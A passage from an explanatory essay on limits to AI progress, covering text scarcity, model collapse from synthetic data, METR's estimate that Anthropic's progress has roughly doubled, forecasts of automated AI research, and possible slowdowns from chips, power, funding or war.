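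If models ran out of new text at 300 trillion tokens, then by the Chinchilla formula, the limited text would add only 0.011 to a model's loss, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This estimate extrapolates to over 200 times as much text as Chinchilla had, and it applies to average text, so a field with few written records could run short much earlier.

### Training on a model's own output

Companies can also generate text to train models on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning against this in a 2024 Nature paper, which named the problem "model collapse". They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next copy, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

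When language models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one article in a thousand mentions a certain dialect, and each generation of models learns from a thousand articles written by the last. The chance that none of those articles mentions it is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and once the dialect is missing, no later generation can recover it.

The result depends heavily on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. In their mathematical example, the error stayed below a fixed limit no matter how many generations followed, and small language models trained on children's stories did not collapse either.

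Developers also filter the data they generate, for example by keeping only solutions with the right answer or programs that run. This check adds information the model did not have. Microsoft trained Phi-4, released in late 2024, on a large share of synthetic text, much of it written by GPT-4o, and Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions. So the collapse experiments are a good reason not to scrape the web carelessly as it fills with AI text, but they are weak evidence that synthetic data will stop progress. Synthetic data helps least where nobody can check it easily, which is also where reinforcement learning has the most trouble.

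### Is AI speeding up the search for ideas?

Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter over three years, or thirteenfold a year. The cost of DNA sequencing fell a quarter as fast. Cheaper chips and price competition also lower the cost of AI, so the decline does not measure progress in ideas alone.

The most direct evidence on ideas is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that it was mainly AI itself. METR found no bottleneck in compute or data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can check that part of the assessment least.

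Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was getting a boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

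METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it is less than half. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by AI. If AI doubles the useful labour, a sensible company will also buy more compute to test the extra ideas. When both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. The acceleration would therefore fade if the company could no longer expand its research compute. This doesn't contradict METR on training compute, because running experiments is a separate use of chips.

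The same formula shows why faster engineering speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's report, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If that share is 70%, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires about four times the research labour.

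In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive that 1.7 from METR's estimates (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7) and revise their forecasts because of it. They forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using its AI ones. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now they all think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

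Much of this depends on a single estimate of acceleration. If the right figure is 1.4, as in METR's comparison across developers, AI accounts for a speed-up of only 1.3. Even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. They kept the runs that matched that speed-up and took their dates from those runs, but could not establish why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

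Some independent evidence supports faster progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record and also above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They note that this is a single data point.

### How strong is the loop?

Ramez Naam (2026) made the opposing case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* six weeks before METR's report. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include that good ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

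A simplified version of the arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that every unit of progress lets AI contribute a further k units. The total is then

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and progress feeds itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds only 11% to 25% to progress. A speed-up of 1.7 would imply a k of about 0.41. That is still well below 1, but it is at least twice as strong as Naam thought.

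His claim that there were no signs of acceleration therefore no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, but his point about resources still does. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 4,096 in a year, so the growth must slow soon.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but is only moderately more inclined to think that this would set off an intelligence explosion. He argues that doubling the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of compute could still become a constraint later.

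The effect of more research labour depends on how far it can replace experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, a hundred times the labour on the same chips gives 12.6 times the progress. But if researchers already have more good ideas than chips to test them on, the extra labour adds almost nothing. Nobody has data from anywhere near a hundredfold increase. METR saw something closer to a doubling, and reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of training without people.

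### Slow bends and sudden stops

Each limit would show itself in a different place, often before it reached the benchmarks.

| Limit | Effect on progress | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Gentle bend | Quarterly additions keep slowing once Rubin sales are in the figures |
| Electricity | Gentle bend | More sites open late, and the single-site record takes longer to double |
| Human text | Gentle bend in pretraining | Loss on new prose stalls while loss on code keeps falling |
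| Ideas | Gentle bend | Research budgets grow, but the compute for a fixed score halves more slowly |
| Money | Possibly abrupt | Spending on compute outruns revenue, and lenders want higher interest |
| War or a legal pause | Stop | Perhaps none |

Funding is the most likely of these to turn a gradual slowdown into a sharp one, because investors can all change their minds in the same month. Even then, progress would slow only after a delay, because large data centres take up to two years to build and companies would probably finish many of those already under way. Cancelled chip orders would be visible long before any effect on the models.

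Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade of the island would cut off that supply immediately. Governments could also halt the largest training runs, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Installed chips would keep running after a blockade, so researchers could keep using them to improve their methods, but a pause could cover that research too.
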